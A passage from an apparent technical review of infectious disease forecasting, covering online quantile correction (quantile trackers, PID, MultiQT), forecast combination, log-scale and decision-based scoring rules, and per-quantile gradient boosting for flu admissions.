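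This method moves both ends of an interval together, so it can't correct forecasts that are consistently too low. When the curves of two models cross, Milanesi and colleagues join them with a straight segment and switch models according to the level. The 50% interval can then extend outside the 95% interval, and they suggest a further step to fix this. Their examples are all synthetic.

### A quantile that moves after every outcome

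Online correction adjusts the forecast after each new outcome, so it doesn't need data from earlier seasons, which didn't exist for COVID-19 in 2020. Gibbs and Candès began this line of work in 2021, and Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani reduced it to a one-line rule, the quantile tracker, in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023).

The rule is gradient descent on pinball loss. At level τ, the slope of the loss is −τ if the outcome y lies above the forecast q, and 1 − τ if it lies below. Both cases fit the expression 1[y ≤ q] − τ, where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Taking a step of size η, the learning rate, against the slope gives

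q(t+1) = q(t) + η(τ − 1[y(t) ≤ q(t)])

For the 0.9 quantile with η = 20, each outcome above the quantile raises it by 18, and each outcome at or below it lowers it by 2. Five invented weeks, starting from 150, look like this:

| Week | Quantile | Outcome | Covered? | Change | Next quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 140 | Yes | −2 | 148 |
| 2 | 148 | 165 | No | +18 | 166 |
| 3 | 166 | 190 | No | +18 | 184 |
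| 4 | 184 | 210 | No | +18 | 202 |
| 5 | 202 | 180 | Yes | −2 | 200 |

The size of a miss makes no difference. An outcome of 1,650 in week 2 would also have raised the quantile by 18.

Long-run coverage follows from adding up the steps. After T weeks,

q(T+1) − q(1) = η × (Tτ − number of weeks covered)

and dividing by ηT gives

coverage − τ = [q(1) − q(T+1)] / (ηT)

In the table, coverage is 2/5 = 40%, which is 50 points below 90%, matching (150 − 200)/(20 × 5) = −0.5. Suppose all outcomes lie between 0 and some bound B, and the quantile starts in that range. It can rise only after an outcome above it, so it never exceeds B + ητ. It can fall only after an outcome at or below it, so it never drops below −η(1 − τ). The numerator's absolute value therefore never exceeds B + η, while the denominator keeps growing, so coverage approaches τ. The argument uses no probability, so it holds even if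 an adversary picks the outcomes.

Convergence can be very slow. With B = 1,000 and η = 20, the bound guarantees coverage within 5 points of the target only after 1,020 weeks, or nearly 20 years. With η = 200, the guarantee takes 120 weeks, but every miss then raises the quantile by 180.

In practice, forecasters track an offset and add it to the model's quantile. The model follows the epidemic, and the offset corrects the model's persistent errors. The same proof applies if the model's errors are bounded.

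### Right on average, wrong during the wave

According to the coverage formula, if the quantile ends a season at its starting value, coverage is exactly τ, no matter when the misses happened. For example, suppose a tracker of the 0.9 quantile has η = 100 and no underlying forecast model. It starts at 100, and weekly admissions are 200, 300, 400, 300 and 200, then 100 or fewer until week 30. The first three outcomes exceed the quantile and raise it to 370. The other 27 are covered and lower it by 10 each, back to 100.

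Coverage is 27/30, exactly 90%, but the three misses were the three weeks when admissions were rising. In week 10, admissions were at most 100, yet the published quantile was still 310. A hospital relying on it would have run short of beds in those three weeks and kept beds empty for months afterward.

A good forecasting model would remove most of this movement, leaving the tracker with smaller errors to correct. But if the model is too low in every rise and too high in every decline, its errors and the offset will follow the same pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues observed something similar in forecasts of Google's share price, where coverage stayed near its target over the whole series but moved above and below it over shorter stretches.

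They add two parts to the tracker and name the result PID (proportional, integral, derivative) after the controllers in thermostats and cruise control. The tracker is the proportional part. The integral part widens the interval when total misses exceed the expected number, slightly when the excess is small and without limit as the excess approaches a chosen bound. The coverage guarantee then holds even when errors are unbounded, but only because the interval can become infinitely wide and so contain every outcome.

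The derivative part matters more for epidemics. It is a second model, the scorecaster, which predicts the forecast's next error. The full rule is

next offset = predicted offset + r(accumulated excess of misses)

where r is the integral part's response. Long-run coverage is guaranteed however bad the scorecaster is, so a forecaster can try an ambitious one. The guarantee doesn't cover width, though, and the researchers warn that a scorecaster looking for patterns in patternless errors makes the intervals wider and less stable.

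They tested the method on the COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble's forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead, from late 2020 to late 2022. The scorecaster was a quantile regression on the three latest forecast errors, case counts and death counts from all 50 states. These are the results for 80% intervals in California:

| | Hub ensemble | After PID correction |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, whole period | 82% | 86% |
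| Coverage, ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave | 20% | 70% |
| Longest run of misses | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Average width (deaths) | 625 | 858 |
| Median width (deaths) | 512 | 688 |

The ensemble's overall coverage was already above 80%, so a method that only enforced the long-run average would have needed to change little. The correction moved the average further from its target, but it was valuable because it raised coverage during the winter wave, when the ensemble kept predicting too few deaths. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this improvement to the scorecaster, which could learn from errors in other states because most had their winter waves at about the same time.

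The corrected intervals were 37% wider on average, which may account for some of the improvement. The comparison is only with the uncorrected ensemble, not with one whose intervals were all widened by 37%. The ten weeks were also chosen afterward because the ensemble did badly in them. Still, this is the best direct evidence that online correction can help during a surge and not just on average.

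### Why separately corrected quantiles cross

Running a separate tracker for each of a hub forecast's 23 quantiles can make the quantiles cross. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, tried this on 15 teams' one-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in 50 states, a total of 750 series. On average, at least two quantiles crossed in 87% of weeks.

Neighboring trackers collide because an outcome between them pushes the lower one up and the higher one down. Let the 0.5 quantile be 100, the 0.55 quantile 103 and the outcome 102, with η = 20. The outcome exceeds the 0.5 quantile, which rises by 10 to 110. It is below the 0.55 quantile, which falls by 9 to 94. Together they move 19 toward each other, so they cross whenever the gap is smaller than that. Any outcome within the range of the 23 quantiles lands between two neighbors or on one of them, so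 it is no surprise that crossing was so common. The 87% includes weeks in which a single pair crossed by a tiny amount, however, so it says little about how badly the forecasts were distorted. (Models trained separately for each level can also cross, for other reasons.)

Sorting the quantiles before publication restores their order but breaks the coverage guarantee. In the example, the forecaster would publish 94 as the 0.5 quantile, but the tracker for that level would keep updating as if 110 had been published, so the guarantee would apply to the unpublished value. Ding and colleagues prove that for some sequences of outcomes, sorted quantiles never reach their nominal coverage, whatever the learning rate.

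Their solution, the multi-level quantile tracker or MultiQT, keeps a hidden set of offsets and publishes an ordered version of the result. Each week it takes these steps:

1. Add the hidden offsets to the model's quantiles.
2. Replace the result with the closest set of numbers in the right order. This is isotonic regression, which averages neighbors that have crossed.
3. Publish those numbers and wait for the outcome.
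4. Update each hidden offset according to whether the *published* quantile covered the outcome.

In the example, the hidden values are 110 and 94, so MultiQT publishes 102 for both levels. If the next outcome is 120, it is above both published quantiles, and the hidden values rise by 10 and 11, to 120 and 105. If the next outcome is 90, it is below both, and the hidden values fall by 10 and 9, to 100 and 85. The gap shrinks from 16 to 15 in both cases. As long as the model's own quantiles don't change, the gap keeps shrinking by one each week, and the hidden values stop being crossed after 16 weeks. Ding and colleagues call this tendency inward flow, and the coverage proof depends on it.

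The forecaster has to keep the hidden values. If it discarded 110 and 94 and continued from 102, it would lose the record of past errors at each level, and the researchers show that coverage can then also fail permanently.

MultiQT's coverage converges to the nominal value at all 23 quantile levels if the model's errors are bounded, but the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful on the time scale of an epidemic. If η is a tenth of the largest possible error, the bound on the coverage error drops below 100 percentage points only after about a million weeks. The bound covers the worst case and assumes a fixed η, whereas the experiments let η vary with recent errors. The evidence that MultiQT works within a few years is therefore empirical.

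A second theorem shows that, with a suitable learning rate, MultiQT's average pinball loss is eventually no worse than that of the best fixed offsets chosen in hindsight. Leaving the forecasts unchanged is one of those options, so in the long run the correction can't worsen the WIS much. However, raising the learning rate improves the first theorem's bound on coverage but weakens this bound on the loss.

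Ding and colleagues measured calibration error as the average gap between actual and nominal coverage over the 23 levels. MultiQT reduced this error, averaged over states, for all 15 teams at every horizon from one to four weeks, in most cases to nearly zero. Pinball loss stayed about the same or fell slightly, which is consistent with it penalizing overconfidence only lightly.

But these calibration errors are averages over each series' full 68 to 152 weeks. The 30-week tracker example would also have had a calibration error of zero. Ding and colleagues make no claim about coverage within phases of an epidemic, and they list coverage that holds under specified conditions as future work. So their experiment doesn't resolve the objection that a corrected forecast may be too low in every rise and too high in every decline.

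### Matching the best model on every score

MultiQT corrects one forecaster at a time. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Kim, Mahoney and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to combine many forecasters that also learns from each outcome. The method is meant to produce a forecast that does nearly as well as the best individual model under every proper score at once, even if a different model is best under each.

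This is feasible because all reasonably smooth proper scores for quantiles are built from the same simple pieces. Each piece has a level τ and a threshold θ:

loss = 1 − τ if y ≤ θ < q

loss = τ if q ≤ θ < y

loss = 0 otherwise

For a hospital with 150 beds and τ = 0.9, the loss at the 150-bed threshold is 0.1 if the forecast quantile was above 150 but admissions were 150 or fewer, and 0.9 if admissions exceeded 150 but the forecast quantile did not. Pinball loss gives all thresholds equal weight. Other proper scores weight them differently, so a forecast that does well at every threshold does well on all of these scores.

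The algorithm keeps a weight for each combination of threshold, level and model. A weight grows when the combined forecast has done worse than that model at that threshold and level. The algorithm then chooses the quantiles that minimize the weighted shortfall under the worst possible outcome. It can always choose quantiles that don't decrease as the level rises.

For losses scaled to at most 1, the average shortfall against the best model is at most

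4 × √(ln(mNB) / T)

with m thresholds, N levels, B models and the learning rate that minimizes the bound. The researchers tested the algorithm on 127 weeks of COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts, from December 2020 to June 2023, with 23 levels, 18 models and at least 500 thresholds. With those numbers the bound is 1.24, which is larger than the largest possible loss. As with MultiQT, we have to judge the method by its results.

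The combined forecast beat the COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble for national hospitalizations at all four horizons, with larger margins at longer horizons. It also consistently beat the ensemble across the states. A simpler method that weights the models separately at each quantile level by their past pinball loss was about as good as the combined forecast nationally, but worse for states three and four weeks ahead. The simpler method also produced crossed quantiles, sometimes in a substantial share of weeks.

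These headline comparisons use the learning rate that turned out best for each measure, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Kim and colleagues also tried the fixed rate suggested by their theory, and for national forecasts it still matched or beat the hub ensemble. The delay in the data is a more serious problem. As stated, the algorithm updates the weights with each outcome before making the next forecast, but a four-week-ahead forecaster has to wait three more weeks for that outcome. If the experiments followed the algorithm literally, forecasts at the longer horizons, where the gains were largest, used information that was not yet available.

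The results also don't show whether the combined forecast has the right coverage. It can nearly match the best of 18 models on every score and still be miscalibrated if all 18 are overconfident. The combined quantiles always lie between the lowest and highest values the models submitted, so the algorithm can't extend an upper tail that every team has made too short. MultiQT could extend it, and a hub might apply MultiQT to the combined forecast.

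The same paper shows that sorting crossed quantiles never raises the total pinball loss when all levels have equal weight, as in the WIS, but can raise it when the weights differ. Suppose the 0.5 quantile is 110, the 0.6 quantile is 100 and the outcome is 100. With equal weights, sorting lowers the total loss from 5 to 4. If the loss at the 0.6 level counts double, sorting raises the total from 5 to 8. A hub that sorts its quantiles therefore can't worsen its WIS, but it can worsen other proper scores. It also loses the coverage guarantee of online correction.

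### Late and revised counts

A method can adjust for a miss only after the outcome is known. For forecasts one week past the data, the outcome arrives in time for the next forecast, but for those four weeks past the data, three more forecasts are issued first. Ding and colleagues therefore update with the latest available outcome, and their coverage guarantee still holds with a slightly larger bound.

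Delays do more harm in practice than the bound implies. In the 30-week example, a three-week delay keeps the quantile at 100 for the first four weeks. The quantile then climbs as the old misses are reported, reaching 550 in week 9, when admissions have been at 100 or below for a month. The delay raises the number of misses from three to five and nearly doubles the overshoot. A scorecaster can shorten the lag if other data show early signs of the error, as they apparently did in California.

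In the delayed version of MultiQT, each outcome arrives once and is final, but hospitals often complete their reports later. Suppose first reports vary around the forecast's center with a standard deviation of 20%, and final counts are 10% higher than first reports. A 0.9 quantile tuned perfectly to the first reports would cover only 76% of the final counts. Waiting for final counts avoids this error but lengthens the delay.

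With a fixed learning rate η, the tracker's current value depends only on how many past outcomes were covered, not on their order. A forecaster can therefore update it with the first report and correct it after a revision. If the revision turns a covered week into a miss, adding η to the current quantile gives exactly the value that the final count would have produced, but it doesn't correct the forecasts published in the meantime.

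### How little one season can teach

Correcting extreme quantiles requires a long record, and a flu season has only about 30 weeks. Even if the weeks were independent, a perfectly calibrated 0.975 quantile would have no misses in 46% of 31-week seasons. A tracker would lower the quantile every week of such a season even though it was already calibrated. After a single miss, it takes 39 covered weeks to bring the quantile back down, so a correction made in one winter carries over into the next.

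Ding and colleagues corrected each state separately, using records of 68 to 152 weeks. In records that short, a calibrated 0.975 quantile is expected to be exceeded only about two to four times. Pooling states, as Rumack and colleagues pooled regions, provides more outcomes, but those outcomes are far from independent when one wave hits the whole country. Past errors therefore support corrections to the central quantiles much better than corrections to the ends of a 95% interval.

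Forecasts that predict too little change are too high during the spring decline, so a tracker that starts a new season with last spring's offsets also lowers forecasts just before an autumn rise in which they will already be too low. Corrections based on the same calendar weeks in other years avoid this problem as long as epidemics follow similar timing each year. But US flu admissions peaked in early December in 2022 and in the last week of December in 2025, so a correction trained on one of those Decembers would have pushed forecasts the wrong way in the other. For diseases that aren't seasonal, Rumack and colleagues suggest grouping weeks by whether cases are rising or falling, but caution that this may be difficult to do well.

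## Scoring on the log scale and by use in decisions, 2023 to 2026

The WIS is measured in admissions, so any ensemble or correction that learns from past WIS learns mostly from large states and peak weeks. Suppose a forecast for a small state is 100 admissions and 200 occur, while a forecast for a large state is 1,000 and 2,000 occur. Both forecasts predicted half the true count, but without intervals their scores are 100 and 1,000, so the large state contributes ten times as much to the average. Scores with intervals scale the same way. If every quantile and the outcome in the invented forecast were ten times as large, its WIS would be 212 instead of 21.2.

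Delphi's *season summary 2025*, a review by a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found that flu models' scores were about twice as bad around the peak as before or after it. In the European COVID-19 data that Bosse and colleagues analyzed, the average WIS was 15,840 for cases and 31 for deaths, so an average over both would depend almost entirely on the case scores.

### Transforming counts before scoring

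Bosse and colleagues propose transforming the forecast and the outcome first and then computing the WIS as usual. Their main example is the natural logarithm, with 1 added because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Each quantile q becomes ln(q + 1) and the outcome y becomes ln(y + 1). The two forecasts that predicted half the true count then have nearly equal errors:

ln(201) − ln(101) = 0.69

ln(2,001) − ln(1,001) = 0.69

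The invented forecast scores 0.177, and the version ten times as large scores 0.179. (This is different from the logarithmic score, which ranks forecasts the same way on any scale.)

For small errors, the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome is close to the relative error, so a difference of 0.05 means the forecast was about 5% off. Even when the forecast and outcome differ by a factor of two or three, the difference between their logarithms stays close to the error divided by their average.

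The log error also measures how well a forecaster judged the epidemic's growth. If both the forecast and the true count start from the same last observation, then, ignoring the added 1,

log error = weeks ahead × |forecast growth rate − actual growth rate|

Suppose admissions double from 100 to 200 in four weeks, when one forecaster had predicted no change and another had predicted 400. Each misjudged the average weekly growth rate by ln 2 / 4 = 0.17, and each has an error of 0.69 on the log scale. On the natural scale, the errors are 100 and 200, so the forecaster who predicted too much growth gets twice the penalty.

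Scoring on the log scale changes which errors matter most. If a model predicts 20 admissions at the start of a wave and 40 occur, its error is 20, or 0.67 on the log scale. If it predicts 1,000 just after the peak and 700 occur, its error is 300, or 0.36 on the log scale. The second error is 15 times as large as the first on the natural scale, but only about half as large on the log scale. An official who needs early warning of a surge may well prefer the log scale.

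Scoring on the log scale also changes the relative penalties for errors at an interval's two ends. The invented forecast's 95% interval runs from 60 to 170. If the outcome falls inside it, doubling the upper end adds 4.25 to the pinball loss on the natural scale, while halving the lower end adds only 0.75. On the log scale, each adds about 0.017. Hospitals mostly plan around the upper end, but the log scale gives equal relative errors at either end the same weight.

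### Logarithm or square root

Another argument for transforming counts is that even a perfect forecaster has higher scores when counts are large, because large counts vary more. If the predictive distribution is correct and roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS is σ/√π. A transformation can make this expected score about the same for large and small counts. The square root does this if the variance is proportional to the mean μ, as in a Poisson distribution, and the logarithm does it if the variance is proportional to μ², as in a negative binomial distribution with constant k and a large mean.

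The table applies the approximations of Bosse and colleagues to correct forecasts with means of 100 and 10,000:

| Scale | Poisson, mean 100 | Poisson, mean 10,000 | Negative binomial (k = 10), mean 100 | Negative binomial (k = 10), mean 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 5.6 | 56 | 19 | 1,785 |
| Square root | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 8.9 |
| Logarithm | 0.056 | 0.006 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The researchers fitted WIS = c × medianᵝ to the European hub ensemble's forecasts to see which pattern real forecasts follow. The logarithm would suit an exponent β of 1, and the square root would suit 0.5. The estimates ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 across cases, deaths and horizons, so a forecast with a median ten times as large had a WIS roughly seven to eight times as high. The logarithm therefore comes closer than the square root to equalizing the scores, but it overcorrects slightly, so small counts get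 somewhat higher scores.

### Why the score stays proper

Scoring on the log scale means scoring forecasts of ln(Y + 1) instead of the count Y. The logarithm preserves order, so if 500 is the 0.9 quantile of admissions, ln(501) is the 0.9 quantile of the transformed count. A forecaster who wants the best expected score therefore still submits 500. The same reasoning applies to any strictly increasing transformation that the evaluator fixes without using the forecasts or the outcome. Dividing by the last count known at the time of forecasting is allowed, but dividing by the count that later occurs can make the score improper.

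Taking the logarithm of the score, rather than of the counts, rewards overconfidence. In a simulated example by Bosse and colleagues, outcomes come from a log-normal distribution with a spread parameter of 1, but a forecaster gets the best expected logged score by reporting 0.9. This matters because some evaluators compare geometric means of the WIS, and a geometric mean is the exponential of an average logarithm. Delphi reports a geometric mean for each model. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* also compares geometric means, after transforming the counts. If CDC calculated those means over individual forecasts, its ranking slightly favored narrow intervals.

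### Small counts and the added constant

When counts are near zero, the score depends heavily on the constant a in ln(y + a). With a = 1, forecasting no admissions when one occurs gives an error of ln 2 = 0.69, the same as forecasting 1,000 when about 2,000 occur. With a = 10, missing that single admission gives an error of 0.10, while forecasting 100 when 200 occur still gives 0.65. With a = 0.001, missing the single admission gives an error of 6.9.

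As a rule of thumb, the constant a makes little difference for counts above 5a and almost none above 50a. In the European data, a = 0.001 gave the smallest countries the most weight. Setting a to ten times the median count gave countries relative weights similar to those on the natural scale. The researchers suggest plotting average scores by location for several values of a and choosing one that gives places and periods the weights the user wants.

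Intervals that reach zero are another difficulty. Lowering the bottom of an interval from 5 to 0 widens it by only 5 admissions, but by ln 6 ≈ 1.8 on the log scale, as much as raising the top from 100 to about 600. A wide interval is often justified for a small state, where a few chance infections can change the count several-fold. The score remains proper, but its average can depend heavily on places with very few patients.

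### How the European rankings changed

Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, using forecasts from March 2021 to December 2022 for 32 countries. For any single forecast, the models usually ranked similarly on both scales. The rankings differed considerably between scales when they averaged scores over countries and weeks, because the two scales weight those countries and weeks differently. The difference was larger at longer horizons.

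The hub ensemble came first on both scales, for cases and for deaths. In two-week-ahead case forecasts, switching to the log scale made the most difference to the ILM-EKF model and the baseline. ILM-EKF improved because its overshoots counted for less, while the baseline got worse because its intervals often included zero. The researchers had removed about 13% of the observations as anomalies. They had also removed fewer than 0.2% of each model's forecasts, which were wildly wrong and would have dominated the averages. A hub ranking teams would normally keep such forecasts, and including them could change the rankings further.

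Scoring on the log scale does not change coverage, because an outcome lies between 60 and 170 exactly when its logarithm lies between log 60 and log 170. A model can therefore rank several places higher on the log scale even though its 95% intervals miss the outcome just as often.

### The case for counting people

Hospitals need beds for people, not for percentages, which supports Bracher and colleagues' preference for the natural scale. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, describe a standard planning problem that makes this argument precise. A hospital prepares x beds at a cost of C each and loses L for every patient without one. When y patients arrive, the total cost is

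C × x + L × max(0, y − x)

The expected cost is lowest when x is the quantile at level τ = 1 − C/L. With C = 1 and L = 10, the hospital should prepare for the 0.9 quantile. Each unused bed wastes 1, and each missing bed costs 9 more than preparing it would have. These are the pinball penalties for the 0.9 quantile, 0.1 and 0.9, multiplied by 10. On the natural scale, pinball loss is therefore proportional to the money a perfect forecast would have saved, and the WIS averages this over 23 hypothetical hospitals with different costs. This proportionality does not hold on the log scale. However, the argument assumes that a missing bed costs the same everywhere, and 20 unexpected patients might strain a small rural hospital more than 200 would strain a large city.

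Dividing by population only partly corrects for scale. An error of 100 admissions in a state of 1 million people and one of 1,000 in a state of 10 million both become 10 per 100,000. The score stays proper because the population is fixed in advance, but peak weeks still dominate because a state's population doesn't rise and fall with the epidemic. *COVID-19 Hospital Admissions Forecast* (2025), a US government page, warns that state populations may not match the areas that hospitals serve, and calls rates "a rough adjustment".

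Per-head scores also magnify chance variation in small states. If admission counts are Poisson, the standard deviation is 0.41 per 100,000 in a state of 600,000 people with 6 expected admissions. In a state of 39 million with 390 expected admissions, the standard deviation is 0.05 per 100,000.

### Which scales evaluators use

CDC now uses the log scale for its main flu comparisons. Its evaluation of the 2023–24 season used relative WIS on log-transformed counts to limit the effect of large jurisdictions. It left out national forecasts because of their size, although the logarithm already removes most of the difference in size. Hines and colleagues' 2026 review also used the log scale for hospital admissions.

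Other evaluators report several scales. For 2024–25, Delphi listed the average WIS, the WIS per 100,000 people and the geometric mean side by side. Its submitted forecast scored best among its own flu models on the natural scale, but another of its models would have scored about 10% better per head. The standard deviation of a model's scores was often larger than their mean, so a few extreme weeks could easily change the ranking of models this close together. Delphi's COVID-19 report for February 2026, *Recent scores* (2026), also sorts states by WIS per capita.

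Hubs can now show scores on both the natural and log scales without extra programming. The manual for a dashboard tool, hubverse's *Package 'hubPredEvalsData'*, describes log-scale scores in columns beside the natural-scale ones, with coverage listed only once. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting both scales, and also suggest that users could add up scores from several scales with weights of their choice. Publishing both is sensible because each gives practical information that the other doesn't. A single ranking is harder to justify, particularly when developers, or AI systems that write forecasting programs, build models to minimize whichever score a hub has chosen.

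### A threshold for usefulness

Neither scale shows whether a forecast was good enough to act on. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, try to measure this with the Weighted Contextual Interval Score, or WCIS. The user first chooses a threshold δ, the error beyond which a forecast has no practical value. The median m and each of the K intervals then get a penalty between 0 and 1:

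median penalty = min(|y − m| / δ, 1)

interval penalty = min((α/2) × IS_α / δ, 1)

The WCIS is the average of these K + 1 penalties. Zero is perfect and 1 means useless.

In the invented forecast, the median misses by 40, and the weighted interval scores are 30.25 for the 50% interval and 2.75 for the 95% interval. If a hospital system can add or remove 50 beds in time, δ = 50 and the WCIS is (0.80 + 0.605 + 0.055) / 3 = 0.49. For a system that can adjust by only 25 beds, the first two penalties reach their limit of 1 and the WCIS rises to 0.70. The same forecast scores worse for the second system because that system is less able to correct a plan based on it.

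Marshall and colleagues tested the score on forecasts of COVID-19 bed occupancy at 42 Maryland hospitals from July 2021 to July 2022. They set δ to each hospital's typical daily change in capacity multiplied by the number of days ahead. Forecasts 14 days ahead generally scored better than those 2 days ahead, despite their wider intervals, because hospitals had more time to correct a mistake. This ranking results from the chosen threshold and doesn't mean the 14-day forecasts were more accurate.

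They also scored the COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble's state forecasts from May 2021 to May 2022. This time δ came from past changes in each state's bed capacity. The four-week-ahead forecasts were much less useful during surges and declines than in steadier periods, and their usefulness varied more over time than between states.

The cap on the penalties makes the WCIS improper. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance of 100 admissions, a 25% chance of 200 and a 35% chance of 300, so the median is 200. With δ = 50, any wrong value gets the full penalty of 1. The expected penalty is 0.75 for reporting a median of 200, but only 0.60 for reporting 100. The forecaster can move the median without changing the intervals, so the expected total score improves too. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the WCIS only for assessing in retrospect how useful forecasts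 were, not for ranking competing teams or building ensembles.

### Dividing scarce beds

The allocation score of Gerding and colleagues is derived from a decision problem and is still proper. An official has K beds to divide among several states and wants as few patients as possible to go without one. Moving a bed from state A to state B raises A's expected shortage by the probability that A would have needed the bed, and lowers B's by the probability that B will need it. The best division makes these probabilities equal, so each state receives its own forecast quantile at a common level τ, chosen so that the quantiles add up to K.

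Once the true needs yᵢ are known, the score compares this division xᵢ with the best one possible in hindsight:

allocation score = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, Σ yᵢ − K)

The second term is the shortage that no division of the beds could have avoided. The score is therefore the number of patients who went without a bed because the beds were in the wrong place. It is proper because forecasters expect the division based on their true beliefs to leave the smallest shortage.

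Suppose there are 600 beds, and 150 patients in state A and 450 in state B will need one. Two forecasts give the following medians. Each predictive distribution has the same shape as the invented forecast, with a 50% interval from 0.85 to 1.18 times the median and a 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.7 times. Because the shapes are identical, using either forecast means dividing the beds in proportion to its medians.

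| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, state A (outcome 150) | 100 | 200 |
| Median, state B (outcome 450) | 300 | 400 |
| Average WIS | 54.4 | 27.2 |
| Beds sent to A and B | 150 and 450 | 200 and 400 |
| Patients without a bed | 0 | 50 |

Forecast 2 has half the WIS of forecast 1, but allocating beds by it leaves 50 patients in B without a bed while 50 beds stand empty in A. Forecast 1 is much too low in both states, but it correctly predicts that B will need three times as many beds as A. Forecast 2 also has the lower WIS on the log scale, about 0.11 compared with about 0.22 for forecast 1.

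The result also depends on the supply. Forecast 2's allocation score would be zero with 450 beds or fewer, because none would have been wasted, and with 675 or more, because both states would have had enough. Allocation mistakes matter most when supply is close to total need.

### Allocation during the Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of daily COVID-19 admissions 14 days ahead, in an imaginary problem with 15,000 units of a medical resource to divide among the states. For January 3, 2022, near the national peak, there were 19,581 admissions. Results for some of the ten models, and for a simple division by population, were:

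| Method | Allocation score | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 |
| Division by population | 865 | – |
| Hub ensemble | 873 | 159 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 | 213 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS but the third-worst allocation. Allocating by its forecasts would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but they captured the states' relative needs better.

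The two scores agreed more closely over a longer period. Among nine models with forecasts for 13 weeks, the same four ranked highest on both. The model with the best WIS, JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, ranked fourth on allocation. The hub ensemble had the best average allocation score, 389, and was the only forecast to beat allocation by state population, which scored 464.

The researchers had to estimate full distributions from the submitted quantiles, and they note that doing this after submission makes the score improper. A hub could avoid the problem by announcing the rule in advance and asking teams to submit their allocations. The exercise also assumes that each admission needs one unit and that officials care only about the total shortage, not about how fairly the states share it.

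### Dependence on one decision

One objection to the allocation score is that it judges forecasts by a single assumed decision, which most users will never face. Forecast 1 divides 600 beds perfectly, but its medians add up to 400, and 600 patients arrive. An official who used it to decide how many beds to buy would buy far too few. Doubling every number in a forecast changes how many beds the official would buy, but not how a fixed supply is divided.

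Gerding and colleagues reply that the WIS is not neutral either. It corresponds to buying beds at a range of costs, and its designers chose the weights to approximate the CRPS, not to match any public health decision. An evaluator who doesn't know the supply K can average the allocation score over many values of it. On the January 3 forecasts, the models' ranks were fairly stable as K varied, and CU-select stayed first under both sets of weights the researchers tried. But averaging over K only covers versions of the same allocation problem. The researchers accept that no single score suits every user, and that some uses, such as informing the public, may be impossible to express as a numerical loss.

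They propose publishing decision-based scores alongside the usual ones, which is easier to defend than replacing the WIS. The allocation score is a particularly poor check on intervals. In the two-state example, halving or doubling the width of every interval relative to its median would not change where the beds go, as long as the two distributions kept a common shape. An overconfident forecast can therefore have a perfect allocation score, so an official who also relies on its 95% intervals needs to check their coverage separately.

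## Training a separate model for each quantile, 2023 to 2026

A hospital that prepares for the 0.9 quantile of admissions needs that quantile to be right. Forecasters who use a negative binomial distribution calculate it from a mean and a size parameter k, so if the assumed shape is wrong, the quantile will usually be wrong too. They can avoid assuming a shape by training a separate model for each of the 23 quantile levels that a hub requires. Ray and colleagues built their model Flusion mainly this way, and it finished first in FluSight in 2023–24.

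Flusion averages the quantiles of three models. Two use gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, and the third is a Bayesian autoregression. The main boosting model would have come first even on its own.

### From admissions to a training target

At the start of that season, the federal admissions data covered only one winter of normal flu activity. Ray and colleagues therefore added two signals with longer records. FluSurv-NET reports flu admission rates from selected hospitals, and ILI+ estimates the share of outpatient visits that are due to flu. They trained the boosting model on all three signals and all locations together, so a steep rise in outpatient visits in one state years earlier could inform a forecast of admissions in another.

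Each week, the procedure for admissions had these steps:

1. Divide the counts by population to get admissions per 100,000 people.
2. Take the fourth root.
3. Divide by the 95th percentile of the location's past values, then subtract their mean.
4. Define the training target as the change from the last reported week to the week being forecast.
5. For each of the 23 quantile levels, fit a boosting model that minimizes pinball loss.
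6. Repeat each fit 100 times, using a random 70% of the seasons each time, and take the median of the 100 predictions.
7. Add the last reported value back and reverse steps 3, 2 and 1.

Suppose a state of 5 million people reported 200 admissions last week, or 4 per 100,000. The fourth root is 1.414. Dividing by the state's 95th percentile, say 2, and subtracting the mean after scaling, say 0.5, gives a transformed value of 0.207. If the model for the 0.9 quantile predicts a change of +0.1, the transformed forecast is 0.307. Reversing the steps gives (0.307 + 0.5) × 2 = 1.614, then 1.614⁴ = 6.79 per 100,000, or about 339 admissions. If the model for the 0.1 quantile predicts a change of −0.1, the forecast is about 109 admissions. Although the changes are symmetric, the interval extends 139 above the last count and only 91 below it.

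The model has 114 inputs, including the location, its population, the forecast horizon, the number of weeks before or after Christmas, and the level, slope and curvature of the recent data. It doesn't use the current week's data from other states or signals. Other states and signals contribute only through the past examples it trained on.

### How boosting fits a quantile

For a given level τ, the software package LightGBM starts with the τ quantile of all the training targets. It then builds a decision tree, which sorts the training examples into groups with similar inputs, such as weeks just before Christmas in which flu was already rising fast. Within a group, the constant shift that minimizes pinball loss is the τ quantile of the remaining errors. LightGBM moves the forecast part of the way there:

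new forecast = old forecast + 0.1 × (τ quantile of the errors in the group)

If the 0.9 quantile of the errors in a group is 0.2, forecasts for that group rise by 0.02. The next tree starts from the new errors and may group the weeks differently. Ray and colleagues kept LightGBM's default settings, so each model had 100 trees. Each weekly forecast required fitting 2,300 models, one for each combination of 23 quantile levels and 100 resamples.

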